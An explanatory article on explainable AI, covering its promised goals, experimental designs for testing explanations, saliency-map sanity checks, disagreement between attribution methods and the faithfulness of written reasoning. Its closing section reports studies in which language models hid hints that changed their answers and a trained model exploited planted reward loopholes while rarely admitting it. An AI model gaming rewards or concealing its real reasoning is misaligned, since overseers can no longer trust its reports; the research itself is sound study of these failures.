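# What explainable AI promises, and the evidence for each promise

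## What has explainable AI promised, and to whom?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the research field that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. An explanation is information that accompanies an output and should show why the system produced it. If a bank's software rejects a loan application, an explanation might list the figures in the application that counted most against the applicant. Such work goes back to the 1970s, but Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that it consolidated into a field in 2016. That year, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, announced an XAI programme, and the European Union adopted a data protection law that arguably gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions.

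### Why so many models are black boxes

Early AI systems drew logical inferences from symbols that a person could more or less read, and their builders could print a trace of the steps. According to DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), the call for proposals that opened the programme, those systems proved too expensive to build and too brittle for the real world. Machine learning replaced them. A learning program adjusts many numbers until the model's outputs fit a set of examples, and nobody decides what any single number stands for. Such models are called "black boxes" because an engineer can inspect the inputs, the outputs and every number in between and still not know why the model classified one scan as a tumour but not the next.

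How opaque a model is depends on who is looking at it. Afroogh and colleagues point out that a model can be understandable to its developers but opaque to the doctor who uses it. Secrecy can make even a one-line formula opaque to people who aren't allowed to see it. Biewer, Baum and colleagues (2023) note that intellectual property law usually bars the owner of a car or a machine from examining the software that runs it.

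### The kinds of explanation, worked on one loan

Suppose a lender scores applicants like this:

score = 2 × income band − 3 × missed payments + 1 × postcode grade

The lender requires a score of at least 7.5. The average applicant has income band 3, half a missed payment and postcode grade 3, so scores 7.5. One applicant is in income band 4, has missed one payment and lives in a grade 2 postcode. Her score is 8 − 3 + 2 = 7, so the lender turns her down.

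Anyone who can see this formula already has an explanation, because the model is simple enough to read. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) uses "interpretability" to mean the degree to which people can understand a model or a decision, and by that definition the formula is highly interpretable. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) argues for using such models when the stakes are high, because they provide their own explanations, which match what the model computes. But a simple form doesn't guarantee that a model is easy to understand. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, observed that a formula with very many inputs, or a very deep decision tree, can be harder to understand than a compact neural network. Single weights can also mislead. The weight that links vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending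 on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

A feature attribution assigns each input a share of the output. For a formula like the lender's, an input's share is its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average.

| Input | Applicant | Average | Weight | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income band | 4 | 3 | +2 | +2 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0.5 | −3 | −1.5 |
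| Postcode grade | 2 | 3 | +1 | −1 |
| Sum | | | | −0.5 |

The shares add up to the gap between her score and the average score. A different comparison would give different shares that are equally correct. Against an imaginary applicant with zero on every input, they would be +8, −3 and +2, and the postcode would appear to have helped her.

A neural network has no such simple weights to multiply, so researchers estimate the shares. For images, they often compute a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that would most change the output if altered. Another well-known method, LIME, fits a small linear model to the large model's behaviour near one input. Lipton cautions that a saliency map holds only for the exact image it was computed from, and that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map.

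A counterfactual explanation gives a change to the input that would have changed the output. If this applicant had missed no payments, for example, she would have scored 10 and received the loan. She would also have received it with a postcode of grade 3, which would have given her a score of 8. Whoever designs the explanation has to choose among such counterfactuals. The first shows her something she can do differently in future, while the second raises the suspicion that postcode is a proxy, an input correlated with a protected attribute (one on which the law forbids unequal treatment, such as ethnicity).

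Explanation by similar examples presents earlier cases that the model represents in much the same way as the current one. The lender could show two past applicants with nearly identical figures who were both refused. Lipton compares this to doctors supporting a treatment plan with case studies.

Finally, a language model can write out its reasoning before it answers, or justify the answer afterwards. Prose is the easiest of these forms to read, and perhaps also the easiest to get wrong. "Her missed payment outweighed her good income" sounds like a sensible account of the refusal, but it is false. Measured against the average, she gained 2 points for her income and lost 1.5 for the missed payment, and she would not have fallen below the line without the postcode. Lipton had already noted this danger in 2016, in a system that described a game-playing program's strategy in words. Its developers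 had trained it to imitate human players' explanations, so its accounts could be plausible without describing what the program did.

A common scheme for sorting these methods separates local explanations of one output, such as the table of attributions, from global explanations of the whole model, such as the lender's formula. It also separates model-specific methods, which use a model's internal structure, from model-agnostic ones, which work with any model. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) adopts this scheme in its work on the EU's AI Act.

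### From one promise to twenty-nine

DARPA's programme aimed to let end users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. The call described two such users, an intelligence analyst who must decide whether to investigate activity that an algorithm has flagged, and a test operator who must decide how to use an autonomous system on future missions. The programme began in May 2017, with eleven teams building explainable systems and a twelfth studying the psychology of explanation. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, a 2019 account of the first phase, Gunning and Aha wrote that users should learn why the system did one thing and not another, when it succeeds and fails, when to trust it and how to correct its errors.

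DARPA promised that people would "appropriately" trust AI, which does not always mean trusting it more. The analyst's algorithm often raises false alarms, and an explanation that prompts the analyst to discard a false alarm is as successful as one that prompts the analyst to pursue a real lead.

Lipton complained in 2016 that papers called models interpretable without defining the word or saying what interpretability was for. He reasoned that people who ask for interpretability must want something that the usual measures of a model miss, since those measures need only its predictions and the right answers. In the literature, he found hopes that interpretability would bring trust, clues about cause and effect, models that hold up in new conditions, more information for human decision-makers, and fair and ethical decisions.

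He found trust the hardest to define. If it means confidence that a model performs well, then a sufficiently accurate model justifies that confidence and an explanation adds nothing. But trust might instead mean willingness to hand over control, which depends on which cases the model gets wrong. If a model errs only where people also err, it can take over without making results worse on average. If it errs on cases people find easy, a person still needs to watch it, even when its average accuracy is high.

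His example for new conditions was a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and assigned lower risk to patients who also had asthma. This matched the data because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, patients with asthma would have lost the treatment that kept them alive. Examining what the model had learned could reveal this problem, which testing its accuracy on past records would not.

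Confident statements about trust still continued. *Trust in AI* (2022) collects several, including an editorial in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* that called opening algorithms to interpretation "a necessary first step" towards trust, and Google's guidance that interpretability is crucial to trust. The paper argues that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust.

Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021) compiled the fullest list of these promises in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*. They searched the literature, found more than 100 publications that presented explainability as indispensable to some goal, and made a table of 29 such goals, including accuracy, accountability, usability and verification. The table also records whether each publication had tested its claim, and most had not. For trust, the goal with the most entries, 67 publications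 had not investigated the claim empirically and 11 had. Of those 11, two found supporting evidence, three had mixed results and six were inconclusive. For fairness, 31 publications had not investigated the claim and three had.

That was the position in 2021. MIT Lincoln Laboratory later ran a much larger search, covering 18,254 papers on explainable AI, and found 126 (0.7%) that had validated their methods with people. This figure slightly overstates the problem, since most of the papers made no explicit claim about human users. About half of the papers that did claim their methods were interpretable to humans included no such validation.

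### Who is supposed to benefit

A list of 29 goals is too long to test one by one, and many of them overlap. Biewer and colleagues, a group of computer scientists, philosophers, psychologists and lawyers, named a handful that cover most of the list. Explanations are supposed to produce warranted trust, which rises and falls with the system's actual trustworthiness. They should improve the decisions people make with AI systems, for instance by increasing situation awareness, an operator's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will come next. They should make human oversight effective, so that a person with the necessary authority notices when a system goes wrong and corrects or stops it. They should also help people identify and reduce discrimination. Biewer and colleagues add that it is often unclear how the various explanations are meant to achieve these goals.

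Langer and colleagues add another promise, this one to developers, who hope explainable AI will help them find and fix faults. Each of these promises is made to a different group.

| Person | What explanations should provide | Example |
|---|---|---|
| User, who decides with the system's advice | Warranted trust and better decisions | A loan officer with a score on the screen |
| Operator, who runs an automated system | Situation awareness | A soldier who sends an autonomous vehicle along a route |
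| Overseer, who answers for the system's outputs | Effective oversight | A university employee who checks automated scores of PhD applicants |
| Developer | Discovery and repair of faults | An engineer whose classifier relies on irrelevant inputs |
| Person affected | Protection from discrimination | A refused loan applicant |

One person can fill several of these roles, and a single promise, such as better decisions, can be modest or ambitious. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020) ask whether people decide better with an explanation than with the prediction alone. They also state the ideal that person and machine together should do better than either alone, which researchers call complementary performance. This is a much more demanding standard, because a user can gain from an explanation and still do worse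 than the AI system would alone.

The interests of these people can also conflict. The refused applicant wants to know exactly what to change, but the lender has reason to withhold it, because applicants can improve some of the figures in a credit score without becoming more likely to repay. Lipton's example is the debt ratio, which a borrower can improve by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same as before. Langer and colleagues similarly note that explaining a low mark on a selection test may teach job applicants to beat the test. Users' interests can also conflict with those of the managers who choose a system for them and want staff to accept it. An explanation that made every recommendation more convincing, including the wrong ones, would please the managers but leave the users worse off.

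Langer and colleagues distinguish between a system being fair and people being able to tell whether it is. Explanations directly affect the second. In the loan example, the attributions show the applicant that her postcode counted against her, but they don't change the formula. She benefits only if somebody acts on that information.

### The chain behind every promise

The promises differ, but they all assume that the explanation is true of the model, that the person understands it, and that this understanding changes what the person does. Langer and colleagues describe a general version of this sequence, in which explanatory information leads to understanding and understanding leads to some goal being met, while circumstances strengthen or weaken each step. Gunning and Aha describe a similar process, in which an explanation shapes the user's mental picture of the system, and this picture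 affects performance and trust.

The chain can break at its first link because explanations are often approximations, and even a fluent or attractive one may not be faithful, meaning that it may not accurately describe what the model did. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, requires that a system give evidence or reasons for its outputs, that the intended audience can understand these explanations, that the explanations correctly reflect how the system reached the output, and that the system operate only under the conditions it was designed for and only when sufficiently confident. The guidance separates the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of a decision, since a correct diagnosis can come with a false account of how the model reached it. People also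 give false accounts of their decisions. Lipton cites college admissions officers who credited decisions to an applicant's "leadership" or "originality" when the real reason was race or sex.

People can still misunderstand an explanation once they have it. The applicant who sees −1 beside her postcode may conclude that living there always lowers anyone's score by one point, when the number holds only in comparison with the average applicant. She may also think she understands the explanation when she does not, an illusion that Langer and colleagues suggest researchers should look for. More detail can add to the confusion. Phillips and colleagues acknowledge that a full account of a system's processing may be useless to a lay audience, while a short, clear one leaves out part of what happened.

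Even a true explanation that the person understands may change nothing. A loan officer can see that the postcode tipped the decision but have no authority to overrule the score, or no time to try. None of the four principles covers this case, since Phillips and colleagues expressly leave aside how people use a system once it is in service. People can also understand a false explanation and act on it. An officer who reads, wrongly, that the applicant's address played no part will understand the statement and may stop looking for discrimination because of it.

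## How can a promise about explanations be tested?

Suppose a bank gives its loan officers an AI system that explains its scores, and their decisions improve. The explanations may have caused the improvement, but the scores alone might have helped just as much. Researchers can test this by randomly assigning people to see the scores with or without explanations. Everyone judges the same cases, and the researchers already know the right answers, for example because the borrowers have since repaid or defaulted.

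### Four groups

| Group | What participants see | Compared with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | The case | – | – |
| Advice | The case and the AI's answer | Alone | The effect of the advice |
| Explanation | The case, the answer and an explanation | Advice | The effect of adding any explanation at all |
| Placebo | The case, the answer and a placebo explanation | Explanation | The effect of the information in the real explanation |

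A placebo explanation is text or graphics that look like an explanation but carry no information about the decision. Many experiments don't include one and only compare explanations with no explanation. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) calls this a flawed control, arguing that almost any explanation that isn't obviously false will make users more satisfied. An extra panel on the screen might also slow people down or make the system look more competent.

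*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) reanalyses an experiment in which participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Highlighting the words that a feature attribution method picked out raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points (uncertainty range 7 to 13). Highlighting random words, which is close to a placebo, raised it by 7 (3 to 10). The ranges overlap, so the method's choice of words may have contributed little. Without the random highlights for comparison, all 10 points would have seemed to come from that choice.

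Other study designs can test the same thing. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 people explanations that were 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct, in an artificial task where prior knowledge didn't help. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes a design that reveals the prediction and the explanation in stages within one decision. This design needs fewer people, though someone who has already committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it.

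Researchers also have to decide how often the AI should be wrong. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), each participant saw eight science and mathematics problems, and the AI got four of them wrong. If it had been right 95% of the time, most participants would never have seen an error, so researchers could not have measured whether they caught mistakes. But people may be warier of a system that fails half the time than of one they would use in practice.

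### Asking people and watching them

Trust is an attitude that researchers measure with questionnaires, while reliance is behaviour they can observe. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) warns against using one to measure the other. A common behavioural measure, weight of advice, records how far people move from their first estimate towards the AI's. If a loan officer puts the risk of default at 10%, sees the AI's estimate of 30% and settles on 15%, she has moved a quarter of the way, so the weight is 0.25.

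*Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of the field, reports that researchers mostly measure trust by asking people how much they trust a system. Self-reported trust is a weak guide to behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they would rely on the system followed its advice more, but their answers accounted for only 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) adds that people sometimes have to rely on a system they don't much trust.

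The task participants are given matters as much as the measure. Many researchers ask people to predict the model's output instead of making a decision. This directly tests simulatability, which is how well a person can predict the model, and it suits a promise that people will understand the model. But researchers often use it as a proxy for whether people make better decisions, which is a harder question.

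Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, ran a proxy task and a real task with the same photographs of food. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients on a plate, and was right 75% of the time. It explained each answer with either four photographs of similar plates or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. In the proxy task, 183 people who knew the true fat content guessed the AI's answer. In the real task, 102 people judged the plates themselves: 18 had no AI, 19 had only the AI's advice, and 65 had advice with explanations, seeing each kind of explanation for half of the plates.

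| | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: trust (1–5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Proxy task: correct guesses | 64% | 64% |
| Real task: trust (1–5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Real task: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Real task: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People trusted the similar plates more in the proxy task, but the ingredient list more in the real one. A designer who relied on the proxy task would have picked the explanation that real users trusted less. Relying on real users' trust would have led the designer to pick the ingredient list, but people caught fewer of the AI's errors with it. The designer would not have seen this difference in overall accuracy either, which works out at about 74% for the similar plates and 73% for the ingredient list.

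Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from effort. People have to study the explanation to guess the AI's answer, but they can judge a plate without it. When 11 people were asked to think aloud while judging plates, 8 preferred the similar plates, as people had in the proxy task. Talking through each decision may have made them study the explanations, though the sample was small.

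On the real task, people were right 46% of the time alone, 68% with advice and 74% with explanations. The explanations seem to have helped, but people who had them still did no better than the AI, which was right 75% of the time. Two of the groups were very small, although a second run of both experiments gave the same main results. The study had no placebo group, so it cannot show whether the 6-point gain over advice alone came from the content of the explanations.

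### Why higher accuracy can mislead

Accuracy has another weakness. Suppose a loan officer judges whether each of 100 past applicants repaid, and the AI is right about 80 of them.

| | Advice only | Advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (of 80) | 68 | 76 |
| Right advice rejected | 12 | 4 |
| Wrong advice followed (of 20) | 10 | 16 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 10 | 4 |
| **Correct decisions** | **78** | **80** |

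Because these are yes/no questions, rejecting wrong advice always gives the right answer. Explanations therefore raise accuracy from 68 + 10 = 78 to 76 + 4 = 80, but the bank could also get 80 by accepting every answer from the AI and doing without the officer. If her job is to catch the AI's mistakes, the explanations have made her much worse at it, since she now catches 4 instead of 10.

Over-reliance, the share of wrong advice she follows, rises from 10 in 20 (50%) to 16 in 20 (80%). Under-reliance, the share of right advice she rejects, falls from 12 in 80 (15%) to 4 in 80 (5%). Her accuracy improves only because right advice is four times as common as wrong advice.

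*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) describes how people's accuracy must get closer to an AI's the more often they follow it. An officer who follows the advice in 78 of the 100 cases could get between 58 and 98 right, depending on which cases she picks. If she follows it in 92, she must get between 72 and 88 right. So anything that makes people follow the AI more often, even an attractive colour scheme, can raise the accuracy of those who would otherwise do worse than the AI.

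In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with AI advice. Explanations improved accuracy, but they did so by making people follow the advice more, whether or not it was correct.

### Recording the first answer

The two rates still combine different situations. The officer may accept wrong advice because she abandoned a right answer to follow the AI, or because she would have made the same mistake alone. Researchers can tell these apart by having participants answer once before they see the advice and again afterwards. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance, and 20 used this procedure. Suppose the officer never changes an answer the AI agrees with, and her first answers were as follows.

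| First answer | AI's advice | Cases | Correct in the end, advice only | Correct in the end, with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| Wrong | Right | 24 | 12 | 20 |
| Right | Wrong | 12 | 10 | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **100** | **78** | **80** |

Relative AI reliance, the share of her own mistakes that she corrects when the advice is right, rises from 12 in 24 (50%) to 20 in 24 (83%) with explanations. Relative self-reliance, the share of her right answers that she keeps when the advice is wrong, falls from 10 in 12 (83%) to 4 in 12 (33%). Both measures leave out the cases where she and the AI agreed from the start because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, those cases don't show whether she relied on it. They include 8 of the 10 wrong answers she accepted without explanations.

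Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that counting errors in this way still confuses following the AI too often or too rarely with following it in the wrong cases. To separate the two problems, they compare a person with an ideal decision-maker who makes the best possible use of the available information.

The officer and the AI disagree in 36 cases, and the AI is right in 24 of them. If the files contained enough information to settle every disagreement, an ideal officer would side with the AI in those 24 cases and score 92, missing only the 8 cases where both were wrong. In practice the files would settle fewer disagreements, and the ideal score would be lower. Without explanations, the real officer sides with the AI in 14 disagreements and scores 78, which is 14 points below the ideal. If the AI had been right in all 14, she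 would have scored 82. She therefore loses 10 points by following the AI too rarely and 4 by following it in the wrong cases. With explanations, she sides with it in 28 disagreements, for which the best possible score is 88. She now loses 4 points by following it too often and 8 by following it in the wrong cases.

The remedy depends on which problem this analysis finds. An officer who follows the AI too rarely may only need to know how accurate it is, but one who follows it in the wrong cases needs help, or a reason, to look harder at each file. The simple rates can obscure which problem an officer has. Her over-reliance rate without explanations is 50%, even though she would have done better by siding with the AI more often.

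### How often anyone runs such tests

The search by MIT Lincoln Laboratory that found tests with people in only 0.7% of papers on explainable AI comes from Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. Working with a librarian, they searched the Scopus database, picked out the 253 papers whose titles or abstracts also contained phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment", and read those. After they removed 16 as off topic, 128 of the remaining 237 had tested their methods with people. (The laboratory's own summary gives 126.)

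The true share of papers that tested their methods with people is almost certainly higher than 0.7%. The search covered only titles and abstracts, and its list of phrases did not include "user study", probably the most common name for such a test. The position paper *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025) analysed 607 explainable AI papers with user studies, nearly five times as many as Suh and colleagues found. An earlier review, cited by Suh and colleagues, found that one in five of 300 papers from leading AI conferences involved users. Suh and colleagues argue that even if their figure were ten times too low, only 7% of papers would have tested their methods with people.

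Many studies that test explanations on people are poorly designed or reported. Of the 128 papers, 13 did not report how many people took part. Some asked participants little more than whether the output was explainable, or had them compare it with an alternative that contained grammatical errors. Pičulin and colleagues found that most of the 607 papers they reviewed made no comparison with a baseline or a placebo, and that the participants and settings had little in common with real ones. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) found that 82.5% of the peer-reviewed papers it examined gave no reason for their number of participants. Even among the 22 more careful studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used people without expertise in the task.

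### What decision is the explanation for?

Better experiments won't help much unless researchers say what the explanation is for. Guo, Ustun and Hullman argue that researchers can judge an explanation only against a stated decision, which means specifying the possible facts, the available actions, how good each action is given each fact, and what the person knows when choosing. In their example, a physician decides whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy that finds disease scores 1, a needless biopsy scores 0, and no biopsy scores a fixed amount in between.

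They then prove that an ideal reasoner who already had the patient's data and the model's prediction would gain nothing from an explanation, because the explanation is computed from these and contains no other information about the patient. People are not ideal reasoners, so an explanation can help them, but only by drawing their attention to something in the data that they would have missed. This limits how much an explanation can help, and researchers can estimate the limit before they recruit anyone to test it.

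Their procedure has three steps:

1. Estimate how much better an ideal reasoner would decide with the details of each case than with only the overall odds. In the biopsy example the gain was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the score without the details.
2. Have people make the decision without the explanation, and estimate how much of that possible gain they are still missing.
3. Run the experiment, and compare the explanation's actual effect with the possible gain.

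If people have little to gain from an explanation, an experiment that finds no effect reflects the task more than the explanation. Guo, Ustun and Hullman found this in a second study they reanalysed, in which people judged whether product reviews were positive. Explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points, but they contained little that people had not already worked out. People had more to gain when detecting fake hotel reviews, because they were bad at it without help.

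When Hullman made this argument in a blog post, *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, some readers objected that better decisions are not the only reason to explain. One said that radiologists who are responsible for their decisions may reasonably refuse to use an accurate system they cannot question, so explanations could be worth having even if accuracy suffered a little. Another imagined an AI counsellor that advises a student against studying physics because she would probably regret it. If she learns that the predicted regret is due to the department mistreating women, she may decide to enrol anyway, for reasons the regret score doesn't measure. Hullman agreed that a fuller account should cover cases where the stated decision leaves out something that matters, but she complained that most papers never state a decision at all, even when the goal is simple.

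### Methods before foundations

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, make a similar complaint about the whole field. They had a language model answer 20 questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. A human check covered only 25 of its answers and agreed with 88% of them. Of the papers, 77% proposed a new method and 56% tested faithfulness, while 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve and 11% included a user study.

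They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used such methods. Three quarters said the methods had helped at least moderately, but 44% did not know how to check whether an explanation was good. More had chosen their method because it was easy to implement (53%) than because rigorous research supported it (29%). Srinivas (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, recalls that the paper grew out of a 2023 workshop that asked for practical applications but received surprisingly few.

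Moshkovitz and colleagues expect that more explainability methods would only add to the confusion, because the field has no clear measure of progress. Deep learning also advanced by trial and error, long before anyone had a theory of it, but they argue that it had such a measure because predictions on shared benchmarks kept getting better.

They exempt research that studies the internals of models to understand deep learning scientifically. Suh and colleagues make a similar exception for explanations that serve scientific discovery, because experts can check the discovered principles directly. The exemption is reasonable because such claims can be tested without measuring whether they help users such as loan officers. For example, if researchers claim that some part of a network handles negation, they can alter that part and observe the output.

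It no longer applies once researchers present the same work as a practical tool. Guo, Ustun and Hullman tested one such use of sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. The task was to decide whether a model had trained on toxic comments. Showing the one or two most important features did not improve accuracy, but showing five improved it by 4 points. A language model stood in for the human judges, and the experiment has not yet been run with people.

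## Do explanations give people a true picture of the model?

An explanation can help people only if it is true of the model and they understand it. Researchers usually test whether it is true without participants, by changing the model or the input and checking whether the explanation changes as it should. They test understanding by asking people to predict what the model will do.

### Scrambling the network

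A neural network's weights, the numbers it adjusts during training, hold everything it has learned. If they are replaced with random numbers, the network can no longer recognise a bird, and an explanation that depended on what it had learned should change too. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps do. They took a network trained on photographs and randomised its weights in 17 stages, from the layers nearest the output back to those nearest the input. At each stage they recomputed the saliency maps and compared them with the originals.

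The simplest maps, which show how much a small change to each pixel would affect the network's score, changed as more of the network's weights were randomised. So did maps from Grad-CAM, which highlights broad regions of an image. But maps from guided backpropagation, which produces crisp outlines, stayed much the same even when every weight was random.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of the labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, even though the network had not learned to recognise digits. If a network trained on CT scans with shuffled diagnoses produced the same maps as one trained on the correct diagnoses, the maps could not explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

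People are unlikely to notice this failure by looking at the maps. An edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model, produces very similar pictures. The outline of a bird may show only that there is a bird in the photograph, even though it looks like evidence that the network recognised the bird.

Integrated gradients, another popular method, multiplies each pixel's estimated effect by the pixel's difference from a blank image, so the photograph remains visible in the resulting map. The bird could still be seen after several stages of randomisation. The signs, which separate evidence for "bird" from evidence against it, lost any relation to those in the original map almost immediately. Maps that show only the strength of each pixel's effect don't show this change.

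Later work mostly confirms the result for guided backpropagation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, lists 13 that work by tracing a network's output back through its layers or by weighting its internal maps. Nine pass the test, Grad-CAM and a variant pass in part, and guided backpropagation and a close relative fail. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) likewise found that all the methods that leave the network's gradients unmodified responded to randomisation.

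Passing the test proves little, however. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that maps made of random noise score very well, because one set of noise never resembles the next. They also explained why a faithful map might change only slightly. Randomising the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, for example, the layers above can't either, so a faithful map should mark the lake as irrelevant both before and after randomisation.

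Binder and colleagues looked for flaws in the randomisation test because a different test had given conflicting results. In that test, they blurred the parts of each image that a map ranked highest and measured how the network's output changed. Guided backpropagation did substantially better than simple gradient maps on this test, but worse on the randomisation test. Binder and colleagues agree that explanations should depend on the network's weights, but they warn against choosing or rejecting a method on the randomisation test alone.

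The result can also depend on how researchers compare two maps. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tested explanations of a medical image classifier. One method's maps from before and after full randomisation scored 0.963 out of 1 on a common similarity measure, which looks like a clear failure, but the most important tenth of the image overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. *Playing the network backward* (2026) still uses the randomisation test but leaves out one of the original similarity measures because of Binder and colleagues' findings.

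Tests that alter the input have produced some good results for attributions. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) masked a forecasting model's inputs in order of their attributed importance, and the forecast deteriorated far faster than when the order was random. This held across 30 series drawn at random from about 175,000. But random order is a weak baseline, and an attribution can beat it while being wrong about direction (whether an input pushes the output up or down). *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested SHAP, a widely used method that averages an input's effect over many combinations of the other inputs. The study applied SHAP to 116 features inside a language model, then altered each feature to measure its effect. SHAP's importance ranking had a correlation of about 0.26 with the features' real effects in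 a simple classifier. The correlation for direction was −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero.

### Different explanations of one prediction

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one attribution method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. They expected the methods to agree on which inputs mattered most, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the outcome, though not on the exact numbers. One interviewee recalled a refused loan where one method gave a reason to trust the model, because it showed bankruptcy counting towards the refusal, but another method showed bankruptcy counting against it.

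Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets. For a neural network that rated criminal defendants using seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for multiple defendants. For a model that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs gave fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words the same rank. On images, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely when they divided each picture into large regions (a correlation of 0.90), but integrated gradients and another pixel-level method had almost no correlation (0.001).

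In one study, 25 practitioners and academics saw pairs of conflicting explanations and were asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the answers, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or admitted they had no way to decide.

Disagreement doesn't prove that any of the methods is wrong. The lender's formula from earlier (2 × income band − 3 × missed payments + 1 × postcode grade) is simple enough to show why. For the refused applicant, three common calculations give these attributions:

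| Input | Weight alone | Weight × value | Weight × difference from average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income band | +2 | +8 | +2 |
| Missed payments | −3 | −3 | −1.5 |
| Postcode grade | +1 | +2 | −1 |

All three columns are true of the formula. The left column gives the effect of one more unit of each input, and the other two give the earlier comparisons with an all-zero applicant and an average one. Yet missed payments rank first in one column and income ranks first in the other two. Her postcode appears to help her in two columns and hurt her in the third. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that attribution has no unique answer without further assumptions, so a disagreement between methods is informative only if they compute the same quantity. A loan officer who sees a column headed "reasons for refusal" cannot tell which quantity it contains.

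Faithfulness tests may not settle this question either. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) applied three attribution methods to a program that plans delivery routes. Altering the stop that a method ranked highest changed the program's decision in roughly half of the steps. The three methods' results on this test were within 2 percentage points of each other, even though they highlighted different kinds of input.

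Some of the variation is noise. LIME and the common version of SHAP estimate attributions from random samples, so running either one twice on the same input gives different numbers, as *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) points out. The choice of model also matters. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) found that when different types of model make the same predictions, SHAP can attribute those predictions to different inputs. A bank that replaced its model could therefore make the same decisions but give customers different reasons for them.

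### What written reasoning leaves out

Researchers can plant a hint in a question to test whether a language model's written reasoning accurately describes how it reached its answer. If the model answers C without a hint, but D when a hint points to D, then the hint probably changed the answer, and faithful reasoning should mention the hint.

In an early version of this test, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*) gave models sample questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions and wrote plausible arguments for it. Only one of the 426 explanations that supported a biased answer mentioned the pattern.

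Those models had no special training in reasoning. Anthropic tested two that did, DeepSeek R1 and its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025). The study used six kinds of hint, including a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the answer, Claude mentioned it 25% of the time and R1 39%. Both models mentioned hints less often on harder questions. Reasoning that omitted the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

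Anthropic's researchers trained a model in environments with planted loopholes that earned it high marks for wrong answers. It learned to exploit them on more than 99% of the questions, but in five of the six environments it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

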